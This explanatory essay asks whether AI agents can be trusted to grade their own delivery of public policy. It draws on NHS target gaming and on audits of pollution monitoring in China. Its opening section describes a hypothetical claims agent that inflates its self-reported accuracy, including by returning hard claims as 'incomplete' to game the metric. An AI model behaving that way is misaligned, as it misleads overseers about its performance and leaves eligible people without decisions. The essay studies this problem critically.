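# Can an AI system be trusted to grade its own delivery of the policies it implements?

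## What it means for an AI system to grade its own delivery

Public bodies routinely report on their own performance. A benefits office pays claims, then publishes how many it paid on time and how many it got right, and an outside auditor may check the figures. AI agents, software systems that plan and carry out a task in many steps with little supervision, are starting to take over claims handling. Some proposals would also have them report on their own performance.

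Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims for housing support a month. An AI agent reads each application, looks up the applicant's rent and earnings, applies the rules and sends a decision letter. At the end of the month, the same agent reviews its files and writes a one-page report for the minister: 10,000 claims decided, 98.5% of them correctly. Anyone with access to the case system can confirm the number of claims by counting them, but the 98.5% is a judgement about the quality of the work that only the agent has made.

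The agency is invented, but its design is similar to what people propose. *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Global Government Technology Centre Berlin, describes an agent that would process routine benefit claims from end to end with over 97% accuracy, explain its decisions in plain language, and track its own accuracy over time.

Delivery means carrying out a policy case by case, which here means deciding claims and sending letters. An output is something the system produces, such as a closed claim. An outcome is what changes for people, such as a tenant with a right to support receiving the right amount before the rent is due. Wisconsin's licensing department used AI to cut the wait for occupational licences, and it issued 35% more of them in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period, according to *Governments Are Counting AI Tools.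 They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (Beeck Center at Georgetown University, 2026). The licences are outputs, while the outcome is that a nurse starts work three weeks sooner. The Beeck Center cites an estimate of $54 million in extra wages for people like that nurse. It also describes a system that catches more fraud but wrongly cuts off eligible people, and counts it as a failure regardless of its fraud figures.

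The housing agent calculated its 98.5% from its own outputs, but the figure reads like a measure of outcomes because "correctly" suggests that the right people got the right money.

Self-grading means that the system delivering a policy also produces the figures others use to judge its delivery. An audit checks reported results against evidence that the deliverer does not control. For housing support, that evidence could be wage records from employers, tenancy records from landlords, or fresh decisions on a random sample of claims by a caseworker who hasn't seen the agent's reasoning. Rereading the agent's case notes would not count, because the agent wrote them. *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), an Urban Institute guide for American state and local agencies, makes an accessible audit trail one of four principles for agents. An auditor needs such a trail to find where a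 decision went wrong. But the trail records what the system did with the rent figure it had, and someone still has to check whether that figure was right.

Someone has a conflict of interest when they are responsible for reporting the truth but could gain by reporting something else. A claims manager who reports the accuracy rate that determines their own bonus has one. Whether software can have one is harder to say and depends on how developers train and reward it. The case is clearer for the people around the software. Ilves and colleagues advise governments to buy agents as performance-based services and pay per transaction or per outcome delivered. A vendor paid this way has an ordinary conflict of interest if its own agent counts the successful outcomes.

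### Three ways the grade goes wrong

Suppose 600 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong, so the true accuracy is 94%. The minister can end up with a higher figure in three different ways.

One problem is that the agent repeats in the grading the mistake it made in the work. Suppose 450 of its 600 errors come from misreading the rule on irregular earnings and treating a one-off payment as a monthly wage. When it rereads the files at the end of the month, it misreads the rule again and passes all 450. It catches the other 150, which were slips, and reports 98.5% accuracy. This can happen without any motive to mislead, since a scrupulous clerk who had misunderstood the rule would do the same. Instructing the agent to grade more strictly, or five times over, would change very little. Only a grader that does not share the misreading will find these errors, and an agency most needs to find them because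 they affect the same group of people every month.

Leniency is a different fault. A lenient agent can recognise all 600 errors and would mark them wrong in another office's files. In its own files it passes 350 of them as reasonable on the evidence available, and reports a score of 97.5%. This is probably the easiest fault to repair, since a second grader with the same files and no stake in them would be enough. Researchers have measured how far language models favour their own work.

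In the last route, a developer, a contractor or the agency itself has rewarded the agent for a good figure, and the agent has shifted towards working in whatever way raises it. This can happen without anyone misjudging a case. If 1,000 of the claims are hard ones, from people with several jobs or no written lease, and would produce 500 of the 600 errors, the agent can take them out of the count by returning them all to the applicants as "incomplete". That leaves 9,000 decisions with 100 errors, so the agent correctly reports 98.9% accuracy while 1,000 tenants have no decision. This is target gaming, which means improving the measured figure without improving, or while harming, what it stands for. Human organisations did this long before they had AI. An auditor who redecided a random sample of the 9,000 would confirm the agent's figure. To find the problem, someone other than the agent has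 to decide what counts as a claim.

All three figures meet the white paper's 97% threshold, although the agency never got more than 94% of its claims right and got only 89% right in the last version. The minister cannot tell from the figure alone which route produced it.

Another example from Ilves and colleagues shows how shaping might occur. Their imagined agent must approve 90% of construction permits within ten days while rigorously enforcing zoning and climate standards, and it adjusts its approach as it goes to meet its performance metrics. Only the speed target is quantified. An agent adjusting to meet that target could process documents faster or read the zoning code more leniently, and the approval figure would look the same either way.

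### Checking the work and accounting for it

Most objections to an AI system marking its own work apply to self-grading rather than self-checking. An agent checks its own work to make better decisions. Before a letter goes out, for example, the housing agent can recompute the applicant's income, compare the result with its decision and correct a slip. If it does this badly, it wastes some computing time and may spoil a few correct decisions, but the tenant can still appeal and an auditor can still find the error. An agent grades its own work to tell a minister or the public how good its decisions were, so that they don't need to look for themselves. A weak self-grade therefore leaves errors in the work and also takes away the reason to look for them.

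The two also interact. The better an agent checks its own work, the less its own grade can add, because the errors that remain are the ones it cannot recognise. In the misread rule example, if the agent had caught its 150 slips before sending the letters, true accuracy would have risen from 94% to 95.5%, which would have helped 150 tenants. The agent would then have found no errors at the end of the month and reported 100%.

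In practice, grading to steer the work and grading to account for it overlap. *The Agentic State* describes agents that monitor their progress against defined metrics and change their approach to stay on target, while civil servants move into supervising them and refining the metrics. The same metrics are then used for both purposes. This can also happen without anyone planning it. An internal log might show that 99% of decisions passed the agent's self-check, and somebody might copy that figure into an annual report, using a check meant to catch mistakes as evidence of performance.

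Self-grading has advantages in coverage and cost. An agent can review all 10,000 claims overnight, while a team of caseworkers might manage a few hundred. Even if its grades are inflated, a drop could be a useful warning, provided the inflation stays about the same from month to month, which nobody can know without an outside check. Human reporting is imperfect too. Ilves and colleagues argue that in areas prone to corruption, fully logged decisions leave less room for abuse of discretion, and they are probably right that an auditor would rather have complete logs than whatever a clerk chose to write down. This is a good argument for logging, but it doesn't settle who should use the logs to grade delivery.

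### How far governments have gone, and what they count

*Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes a shift from earlier generative tools, which mainly respond to a prompt, to agentic systems, which plan the steps and draw on other systems to reach a goal. A person sets the goal and the boundaries instead of directing each step. The group consists of government officials working under the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, and its members share the view that these capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

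According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 35 of the 36 countries surveyed already use AI of some kind in government, and 27 use it in public services. The survey covers 2023 and 2024, leaves out Germany and the United States, and includes many systems that are not agentic, such as document classifiers and chatbots. *Algorithmic Government* (Henderson and Scrimgeour, 2026) cites an EU analysis of 250 cases in which AI mostly supported service delivery and seldom policy decisions. So agents are arriving in service delivery, where one system handles very large numbers of individual cases.

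The evidence is thinner for agents proper. The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 organisations, including developers, companies and government bodies. None reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy, according to a Korean developer forum's summary, PyTorchKR's *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026). They usually fixed the scope of the task and required a person's approval for irreversible actions, such as payments or deleting data. The interviewers had approached 74 organisations, and nine of the 25 that agreed were Japanese, so the findings cover only organisations willing to take part. In most of them, a person would presumably approve the housing agent's payments. That would safeguard individual decisions but wouldn't settle who calculates the accuracy rate. The organisations' unsolved problems included a shortage of tools for evaluating agents.

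Public-sector plans for agentic AI are well ahead of its current use. The World Economic Forum (2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Capgemini in which 90% of 350 public-sector organisations intended to explore or deploy agentic AI within two to three years, though an intention to explore it is a weak commitment. The British government is still at the trial stage, with a possible national rollout from late 2027, according to its announcement *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*.

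The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in its declared aims. In April 2026 it announced that half of its government sectors and services would move to agentic AI within two years. In the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, expects AI to support decisions and "even evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time". Taken at face value, this makes self-grading national policy. According to the same statement, ministers and directors general will be assessed on their speed and their ability to adopt the change. A version quoted in The National's *UAE to launch new AI-powered government model within two years* (2026) adds "quality of implementation" without defining it. The government promises continuous assessment of performance and impact during the rollout but does not say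 who will carry it out. The first four agents, including one for procurement and one for auditing taxes, followed in May, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects*.

Governments mostly measure activity. The US federal inventory counts tools, listing 3,611 AI use cases for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before. Kansas rebuilt its labor department's systems, and software now decides some cases automatically. *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the old system was available 65% of the time and the new one runs around the clock, that about 90% of people seeking help can get it online, and that training a new employee takes two weeks instead of eight. It does not report the share of automatic decisions that were correct.

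Kansas is not unusual. In the OECD survey, only 10 of 36 countries reported any study of the impact of an AI use case in government, 11 audited systems after deployment, and eight had a way for citizens to give feedback or complain. Yet half of the countries said they base decisions to adopt AI on evidence of efficiency or savings, so at least eight rely on such evidence without having reported an impact study of their own. The easiest evidence for them to get is the figures produced by a vendor or by the system itself.

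An agency also cannot simply look up how well an agent does on a standard test. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks, the sets of tasks that researchers use to compare systems. They looked for benchmarks with realistic public-sector tasks, linked as they are in a real process, and with results for cost and fairness as well as accuracy. None met all the criteria. They also remark that papers on successful agents often define success poorly.

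Some teams grade by hand. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) describes a pilot of the British government's assistant in which staff reviewed and scored 419 conversations and 1,084 pairs of questions and answers. Grading by hand removes the risk that the model repeats its own misreadings when it grades. But the scorers belonged to the team whose product they were scoring, so the result was not independent of the organisation. Hand grading is also slow. A later test with 641 people produced 2,670 questions in four weeks, more than twice as many as the team had scored by hand.

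A success figure from any of these systems is worth little until we know who produced it, what they checked it against, and how large the gap was. The OECD reports that a Korean system for drafting requests for proposals achieves 99.9% compliance with procurement regulations, but does not say who checked the drafts. The same questions apply to a hospital's waiting times and to a coding agent's report on its own work. The housing agent produced its own figure and checked it against its own files. The gap was 4.5 percentage points, which we know only because the example is invented.

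## Hospital and ambulance targets in England

From 2001 to 2005 the British government graded England's hospitals every year, and much of the evidence came from the hospitals themselves. Auditors, inspectors and academics later checked many of the reported results against other evidence, so the gap between reported and actual performance is better known than in most cases of self-grading.

The National Health Service (NHS) provides care through local organisations called trusts, some of which run hospitals and others ambulance services. The "star rating" system gave each trust zero to three stars. A few key targets, which for hospitals were mostly about waiting times, counted for most of the rating, and a longer list of indicators made up the rest. Trusts with three stars won public praise and more freedom from inspection, while ministers and newspapers named those with none as failing. *Hitting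 and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that the health secretary called the first 12 zero-rated hospitals the "dirty dozen", and that six of their chief executives lost their jobs. At one hospital with no stars, nurses asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they were in uniform.

The government also tightened the targets. According to the research organisation OHE, it cut the longest permitted wait for planned hospital care from 18 months in 2000 to nine months in 2004 and 18 weeks by 2008.

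Reported performance improved quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an accident and emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004, although more people were using these departments. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) takes these figures from the National Audit Office, which also found that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied. Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of "category A" calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Three trusts met this target in 2000–01, and 26 of 31 did in 2004–05.

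### Goodhart's law and the kinds of gaming

In the 1980s the British government tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply, and failed. From this the economist Charles Goodhart concluded that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control, which is now called Goodhart's law. People who know their data will be used to control them change what they do or what they write down.

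A study of cardiac arrests in Scotland between 1991 and 1998 found that 6% of the patients whom ambulances reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital. It estimated that 8% would have survived if ambulances had arrived within eight minutes, and 10% within five. English officials reasoned that meeting the eight-minute ambulance target could save as many as 1,800 lives a year. But the Scottish data came from a period when dispatchers had little reason to record anything but the actual time. If a dispatcher now changes 8 minutes 40 seconds to 7 minutes 55, the trust's performance figure rises without any improvement in the patient's chance of survival.

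Bevan and Hood describe three kinds of gaming, all familiar from Soviet industry. A ratchet effect arises when planners base next year's target on this year's result, which gives managers a reason to hold back. Soviet factory directors learned to beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%. A threshold effect arises when every organisation has the same target, because those well above it lose nothing by letting their performance fall towards it. Output distortion means hitting the target at the expense of something important that nobody measures. Planners cannot easily prevent the ratchet and threshold effects together, because basing each organisation's target on its own record strengthens the first and setting a single national target strengthens the second.

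There is some evidence of all three in England. Other researchers had found ratchet effects in hospital cost targets in the 1990s. Several ambulance trusts seemed to aim for 75% and no more, and critics alleged that some reached that figure by moving depots from the countryside into towns, where one ambulance could reach more calls in time.

Output distortion took many forms. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Another target required hospitals to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, and some responded by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

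In the most serious case, a major hospital met its waiting target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. According to the hospital's own incident forms, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and this is probably an undercount. An auditor who checked the waiting times of new patients would have found nothing wrong. The invented housing agent's figure was also accurate, even though the agent had returned its hard claims as "incomplete".

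### What the checks found

Patients were one source of evidence that hospitals did not control. In 2004/05 hospitals reported seeing 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had been seen within that time. Some of this gap may come from faulty memory, since few patients note exactly when they arrive. But the National Audit Office also found weaknesses in how hospitals recorded the time, and some hospital computer systems were more than ten years old.

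The survey also contains evidence in the hospitals' favour, since only 69% of patients had reported a visit of under four hours two years earlier. If the two surveys are comparable, waits did become shorter, though they were longer at both points than the official figures implied.

The Audit Commission, which then audited local NHS bodies, made spot checks of waiting list data at 41 trusts between June and November 2002. It found errors in at least one reported indicator at 19 trusts, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. An earlier investigation by the National Audit Office had found improper adjustments to waiting lists at nine trusts, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Junior staff following an established but incorrect procedure made some of the adjustments, while others looked like manipulation. Four of the nine trusts found the problem themselves, and the other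 five cases came to light only after outside pressure.

Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement caught the ambulance trusts by a different method. They used the trusts' own records to plot how many category A calls each trust had answered at each response time. Beyond the first few minutes, the number should fall gradually, with some random bumps, because nothing about roads or patients changes at exactly eight minutes. In some trusts, the number instead jumped just before eight minutes and dropped sharply just after. The obvious explanation is that staff had changed times slightly over eight minutes to slightly under.

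The inspectors then tested whether these breaks could be due to chance. They fitted a trend line to the calls answered between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes, extended it over the next minute, and compared the predicted number of calls with the number recorded. For example, the trend might predict 260 calls between 8:01 and 9:00 when the trust had recorded only 90. In most of the cases the inspectors judged significant, the recorded number fell outside the range that would contain it 19 times in 20 if the trend had continued.

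About a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their times in this way. One trust had a spike at every full minute, which suggests that staff were rounding times by hand rather than gaming the target, since rounding 11 minutes 40 seconds to 12 minutes gains nothing. Bevan and Hamblin report that inspectors estimated even the most dramatic corrections raised performance by at most 6%, while some trusts had improved by up to 20% since 1999.

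A test like this detects only clumsy alterations near the cut-off. It would miss a late call that staff had moved out of category A, and trusts had ample scope to do that. Some classed fewer than 10% of their emergency calls as category A, and others more than 50%. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms reclassified calls to fit the response time, although the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

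In 2006, after whistle-blowers at one trust contacted the NHS counter-fraud service, an audit found that six of 31 ambulance trusts had recorded response times inaccurately. Some had downgraded calls after the event. In Wiltshire, control room staff had manually changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The practice had evidently continued there even though the inspectors had identified the service as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier and its leadership had changed at least twice since.

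### One figure, four situations

Imagine a minister who reads that a hospital has met its four-hour target. Bevan and Hood point out that the report is compatible with four quite different situations, and that the minister cannot tell them apart without knowing how honest the hospital is:

- The hospital is doing well in everything, including the work that nobody measures.
- Waits are short, but the hospital has let unmeasured care get worse to achieve this, as the eye clinic did. Only someone who examined the neglected patients would find out.
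- The hospital has met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, for instance by leaving patients in ambulances before starting the clock. A survey of patients might reveal this, and a check of the hospital's database would not.
- The hospital has missed the target and hidden the fact by stretching a definition or changing the records. An auditor with independent evidence of arrival and departure times could show this.

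How worried the minister should be depends on who runs the hospitals. Bevan and Hood sort providers into four types by motive. "Saints" report their own failures without being asked. In 2000, St George's, a London hospital trust, drew attention to poor runs of results in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work on its own initiative. "Honest triers" neither volunteer their failures nor manipulate their data. Their example is the Bristol Royal Infirmary, which in the 1990s made no attempt to conceal very high death rates in its heart surgery for children, but honest reporting did not by itself lead anyone to act.

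"Reactive gamers" share the government's goals but will game a target if they have a reason and an opportunity. For example, after the government told family doctors to see patients within 48 hours, many practices reportedly stopped booking appointments more than two days ahead. "Rational maniacs" reject the goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. An example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998 and seems to have been able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion.

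Judging providers by their own figures is fairly safe if most of them are saints or honest triers and stay that way, but the second condition is harder to meet. An honest trust that reports 72% gets a worse rating than a neighbour that turns its own 72% into 76%, so the honest trust's managers may start gaming their figures too. Bevan and Hood compare this to Gresham's law, by which bad money drives out good. Across the studies they reviewed, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. The lower figure corresponds to the three trusts out of 41 in the spot checks and the higher one to the ambulance services, so the range reflects how hard the auditors looked, and at what, as much as how common gaming was.

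Nobody could give a better estimate, because nobody audited the data systematically. England had a health department, a specialist health inspectorate, two national audit bodies and nearly 20 other organisations overseeing health care, yet evidence of gaming mostly emerged by accident. Bevan and Hood call this the "audit hole". They add that a suspicious reader could see it as "Nelson's eye", after the admiral who is said to have held his telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing an order to withdraw. The government had promised shorter waits and trusts were reporting them, so a thorough audit could only have made the results look worse. Soviet supervisors had a similar incentive to overlook gaming. Their own success depended on the same indicators as that of the factories below them, so they tolerated gaming and sometimes encouraged it.

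In 2002, witnesses told a parliamentary committee about the loose ambulance definitions, and four years later auditors found trusts still exploiting them. No document proves that English ministers deliberately ignored the problem. The system that replaced star ratings relied more on self-assessment, and responsibility for auditing data quality passed to a body that had no staff in the trusts. Bevan and Hood instead wanted an independent office for performance data, more visits in person, and some randomness in when and how assessors check. Regulators in Gujarat later tried this kind of randomness when checking factory pollution.

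### Whether the targets worked

Comparisons within the United Kingdom suggest that the improvements in England were real. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also increased health spending and had similar goals, but they did not publish star ratings or sack managers for missing targets. By the end of March 2003, according to official figures, almost no patients in England had waited more than 12 months for planned admission to hospital, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

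Ambulance services showed the same pattern. England met the 75% target on average from 2003. Wales adopted the same target but never met it, and its government reduced it to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005. Scotland stayed below 60%, and Northern Ireland reached 51% in 2005–06. Even if every English trust had inflated its result by six percentage points, the true English figure would have been around 69%, well ahead of the others. Looser definitions don't explain the difference with Wales either, because auditors there calculated that the English way of classifying calls would have given Wales only 0.6% more category A calls.

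Ambulance trusts in England barely improved at answering less urgent calls within eight minutes, which did not count towards their star ratings. This suggests that the ratings produced the gains, rather than a general improvement in ambulance services, and it shows how narrow those gains were.

Public embarrassment seems to have made the targets effective. Bevan and Hamblin describe an experiment with 24 hospitals in Wisconsin, in which researchers published the quality scores of some, sent others their scores privately, and gave the rest no scores. The hospitals whose scores were published made significantly greater efforts to improve than the other two groups. Their managers worried about their reputations, although they did not expect to lose patients over a bad score and did not lose any.

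Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009), went further in defence of the targets. They examined the four-hour rule at all 155 hospital trusts in England and found dramatic improvements between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of the harmful side effects that critics had predicted. Their study is the best evidence against the view that hospitals had merely shifted the harm elsewhere, and it covers every trust, whereas much of the evidence of gaming comes from inspections and anecdotes. It doesn't contradict the patient survey, though, because hospitals could have recorded emergency waits incorrectly without damaging other care. It also doesn't rule out the harm to the eye clinic's patients, which happened under a different target.

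*Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a summary of Gwyn Bevan's research by his university, LSE, reports that Scotland later caught up with England on waiting times after it held its own managers more strictly to targets. It quotes the health policy writer Nicholas Timmins, who had no doubt that the English regime "worked" because it made managers concentrate on waiting. Bevan led the inspectorate's contribution to the star ratings, so he was not a neutral observer, but this makes his evidence of gaming more credible. The summary concludes that targets with sanctions suit services where the measure captures something important and is hard to manipulate. It lists ambulance response times as an example, which is odd because about a third of ambulance trusts had altered theirs.

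Hardly anyone on either side disputes that waits fell in England or that some trusts gamed their figures. We don't know how much of the reported improvement was real for each target, because nobody carried out the audits that could have settled it. Bevan and Hamblin also doubt that a government could avoid gaming by lowering the stakes, since a rating that gives nobody a reason to cheat would probably do little to encourage improvement. In their view, the checks against gaming therefore belong in the design from the start.

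### Waiting lists in 2025 and 2026

Hospitals still supply the figures by which the government judges their waiting lists. The standing target, last met in 2016, is for 92% of patients to start planned treatment within 18 weeks of referral. The NHS met its interim target of 65% for March 2026 but missed four other key targets for planned care, according to the Health Foundation, a British charity. *Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’*, in the trade journal HSJ, cites experts who attributed most of that month's improvement to a record number of entries leaving the list without a reported reason. *Waiting list progress stalls after NHS ‘sprint’* (2026), from the research charity Nuffield Trust, notes that the list grew again in April.

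NHS statisticians find unreported removals by subtraction. Suppose a hospital starts the month with 1,000 entries on its list, adds 200 and reports 170 as completed. It should finish with 1,030. If it reports a list of 1,000, 30 entries have gone without explanation. Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, applied this calculation to the national figures and found an average of about 245,000 such removals a month between April 2023 and March 2025. In May 2025 the list was almost 30,000 shorter than in April, but reported treatment alone could not have shortened it, because hospitals completed only 86 entries for every 100 new referrals.

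Many of these entries should not have been on the list. Hospitals "validate" their lists by removing duplicates, people who have already had treatment, and people who no longer need it. An accurate list is useful, but the government also pays hospitals for the removals. Andrew (2026), the opposition's health spokesman, collected official answers about this in a letter to the statistics regulator. The answers show that hospitals received £33 for each additional "clock stop", the event that ends a recorded wait, above an agreed baseline. Payments for validation came to £32.5 million in 2025–26. At £33 each, that would cover about 986,000 extra clock stops, but the health department says it holds no central count of the entries hospitals removed through validation. Its guidance requires hospitals to get a clinician's agreement before returning a patient to the referring doctor, and to write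 to the patient. The answers contain no figures on how often hospitals comply.

The official defence, set out in NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026), is that hospitals may report only the removals that took place in the current month. If staff discover in June that a patient was treated in March, the entry disappears from the list without ever being counted as completed. Unreported removals also made up a larger share of all removals before the pandemic (17%) than they have since 2021 (14%). NHS England matched the removals of 2025 against hospital records and found that at least 73% of the unreported ones involved some outpatient visit or admission, compared with at least 87% of reported completions.

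This makes it unlikely that hospitals are simply deleting most of these people from the waiting list, but a visit before or after removal does not prove that the patient got the treatment they were waiting for. NHS England has stated reasons for only 113,000 of the removals in 2025, although there were more than two million between April and November alone. In 49% of those 113,000 cases, the patient had started treatment.

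Ministers have described the figures more favourably than NHS England has. According to Andrew's record of a Commons exchange in June 2026, a health minister said that more than 85% of removals resulted from patient care and that validation accounted for the other 15% or so. NHS England warns in its paper that unreported removals are not the same as validation. It also shows that only half of the reported completions were for patients who had started treatment. The rest include patients who declined treatment, whose doctors decided against it, or who died.

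The Office for Statistics Regulation (2026), which independently oversees official statistics, told Andrew that the published figures still meet its code of practice. It added that they do not clearly separate patients who were treated from those whom hospitals removed without treatment, or show how many of those removed later rejoined the list. NHS England planned to investigate the reasons for unreported removals in summer and autumn 2026.

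## Pollution readings in China and Gujarat

English hospitals kept their own records throughout, so researchers had to infer false reporting from odd patterns and occasional spot checks. Two studies of pollution offer better evidence, because each covers a change in who measured it. China's central government removed air quality reporting from city officials' control, on dates that researchers know exactly. In Gujarat, a state in western India, the regulator let researchers assign a different kind of auditor to randomly chosen factories.

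### What automation revealed in China

Since 2005 China's central government has judged city leaders partly on environmental targets. A good environmental record helps them win promotion, but so does economic growth, which in many cities comes from the factories that pollute the air. Until the reform, each city's environmental bureau collected its own readings and sent them to the central authority, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the dirtiest hours or days, or write down a lower number.

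Researchers had already suspected this. Earlier studies found a suspicious break at 100 in cities' daily scores on the old air pollution index, similar to the break at eight minutes in English ambulance times, but could not show whether officials also lowered readings on other days. The public had doubts too. From 2008, the American embassy in Beijing published its own hourly readings of fine particles, which were typically higher than the official statistics.

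The government then automated its monitoring network, city by city, between 2012 and 2014. Stations now send their readings to the central government in real time, and the public can see them every hour. If a station's readings don't fit with those of its neighbours, the system raises an alert. The rules on missing data also became stricter. A daily average now needs 20 hours of readings instead of 12, and a yearly average needs 324 days instead of 60. Under the old rules, a bureau could have discarded the worst 305 days of the year and still published an average.

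Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from just before automation with those from just after. They found that reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher.

Their method is called a regression discontinuity design. They had data from 654 stations in 123 cities, and all the stations in a city switched on the same day. In simplified form, the equation they estimated is:

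P = β₁A + β₂f(d) + β₃A·f(d) + controls

P is the reported PM10 level and d is the number of days since the switch to automation, which is negative beforehand. A is 0 before the switch and 1 from that day on. The function f describes the trend in pollution, and the third term allows the trend to differ before and after the switch. The controls remove the effects of weather, the time of year and permanent differences between stations. β₁ is the remaining sudden jump in reported PM10 on the day of the switch. If a station's trend line reaches 65 on the last day before automation and the new line starts at 100, the jump is 35.

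A jump like this shows that pollution was under-reported earlier, because there was no reason for the air itself to change that day. The government bought new instruments for other pollutants, but stations kept measuring PM10 with the same equipment and method. Satellite measurements of how much sunlight the particles block show no jump. If cities had cleaned up their air to prepare for closer scrutiny, the readings would have fallen. Random instrument failures can't explain the difference, since they would miss clean days as often as dirty ones.

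One possible weakness is that cities could automate before their deadline, and half of those in the first wave did. An official with something to hide might have picked a season when pollution was falling anyway. But that would have made the jump look smaller, so it is more likely to make the estimate too low than too high. The researchers also separately analysed the cities that automated on their deadline.

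The working-paper version, *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019), gives the jump as 35 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with an average of 99.5 after automation. The percentage is calculated from the later, higher figure, so the cities had been leaving out roughly a third of their particle pollution.

In separate estimates for 74 cities, Greenstone and colleagues found a statistically significant jump in 33, and in 12 of these it was more than 75 micrograms. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) reports that the estimates were positive in more than 70% of cities, with an overall increase of about 30%. The official figures were least reliable where residents most needed them, because under-reporting was greater in poorer cities and in those where the air was actually more polluted.

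Other researchers reproduced the result (Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney 2024, *Replication*) and found that it held with different weather data and statistical controls. In one sub-sample they found a jump in the satellite measurements, but it was too small to matter and did not appear in the full sample.

Residents seem to have acted on the new figures. Garnache and colleagues cite the original study's estimates that, after automation, online searches rose by 200% for face masks and 28% for air filters. The government was also telling the public more about pollution at the time, so the corrected readings may not explain all of the increase. Still, people had probably been buying too little protection while officials were telling them the air was cleaner than it was.

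China already had the PM10 instruments, and automation mainly changed who could handle their readings before the central government saw them. This doesn't show that machines report honestly where people don't. A particle monitor also does nothing to reduce pollution, so it isn't grading its own work. The housing agent decides the claims and then judges its own decisions, so it is more like the city bureau than the monitor.

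### How cities regained influence

Real-time reporting made it harder to change a reading after it was taken. But city bureaus still ran the stations and could interfere with the air going in. Some sprayed water near the sensors, which lowers particle levels. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and sometimes removed it when the readings became suspiciously low. Switching a monitor off on high-pollution days also keeps bad readings out of the record, and *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* reports that a monitor in Jersey City, in the United States, took 33% fewer samples on pollution-alert days.

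In 2016, China's environment ministry handed nearly 1,500 pollution monitoring stations to outside firms. Fisman, Wang and Ye studied what happened next in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026).

The ministry had tried to keep the firms independent of the cities they monitored. It divided the country's cities into 12 lots and awarded two lots to each of six firms for 2016 to 2018. It split most provinces between two firms, probably so that it could compare neighbouring cities, and no firm ran stations in its home city. Because the ministry assigned the firms and covered the operating costs, a city could not choose its firm or withhold the firm's fee.

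But the reform did not stop a city from becoming a customer of the firm that ran its national monitoring stations. Cities run additional stations, mostly in industrial zones and less urban areas, and they buy equipment and services for them from the same six firms.

Fisman and colleagues collected 431 such contracts from 2015 to 2018. They compared each city's dealings with its own monitor and with the other five firms, before and after the reform. This controls for changes that affected all six firms, such as a general rise in spending on monitoring. In 2015 the chance that a city and a firm signed a contract in a given quarter was 12.5%, counting only pairs that did business at some point in the four years. After the reform, a city's chance of signing with its own monitor rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to its chance of signing with the other firms.

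After a city signed such a contract, reported pollution at its national stations fell by between 3.3% and 5%, depending on the measure. Satellite estimates of fine particles around the same stations did not change.

The ages of the local leaders suggest that promotion was a motive. By convention, the Communist Party rarely promotes city leaders over 57, and it makes most promotions of city leaders around the National People's Congress, which met in March 2018. The increase in contracts came from cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger at that point, and the effect dropped sharply at 58. If cities had hired their monitors only for convenience, the leader's age should not have mattered.

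Contracts with the monitor also seem to have changed which factories the authorities punished. Fisman and colleagues compared factories within 15 kilometres of a station with factories 30 to 45 kilometres away, whose smoke should hardly affect its readings. After a contract, the quarterly chance of a penalty for air pollution fell by 2.2 percentage points for nearby factories relative to distant ones, a large change given the usual chance of about 3%. Most of this gap came from extra penalties for distant factories, which tend to be smaller and cleaner. Penalties for noise, water and soil pollution did not shift in this way.

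The paper also estimates that collusion undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's benefit in the cities involved. Satellite data suggest that, among cities that started with dirtier air, those with such contracts ended up about 0.56 micrograms per cubic metre worse off than the others. The researchers divided this by another study's estimate that real-time monitoring had reduced pollution by 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms. The percentage therefore compares the damage with the gains from an earlier reform, and only for cities that started with dirtier air.

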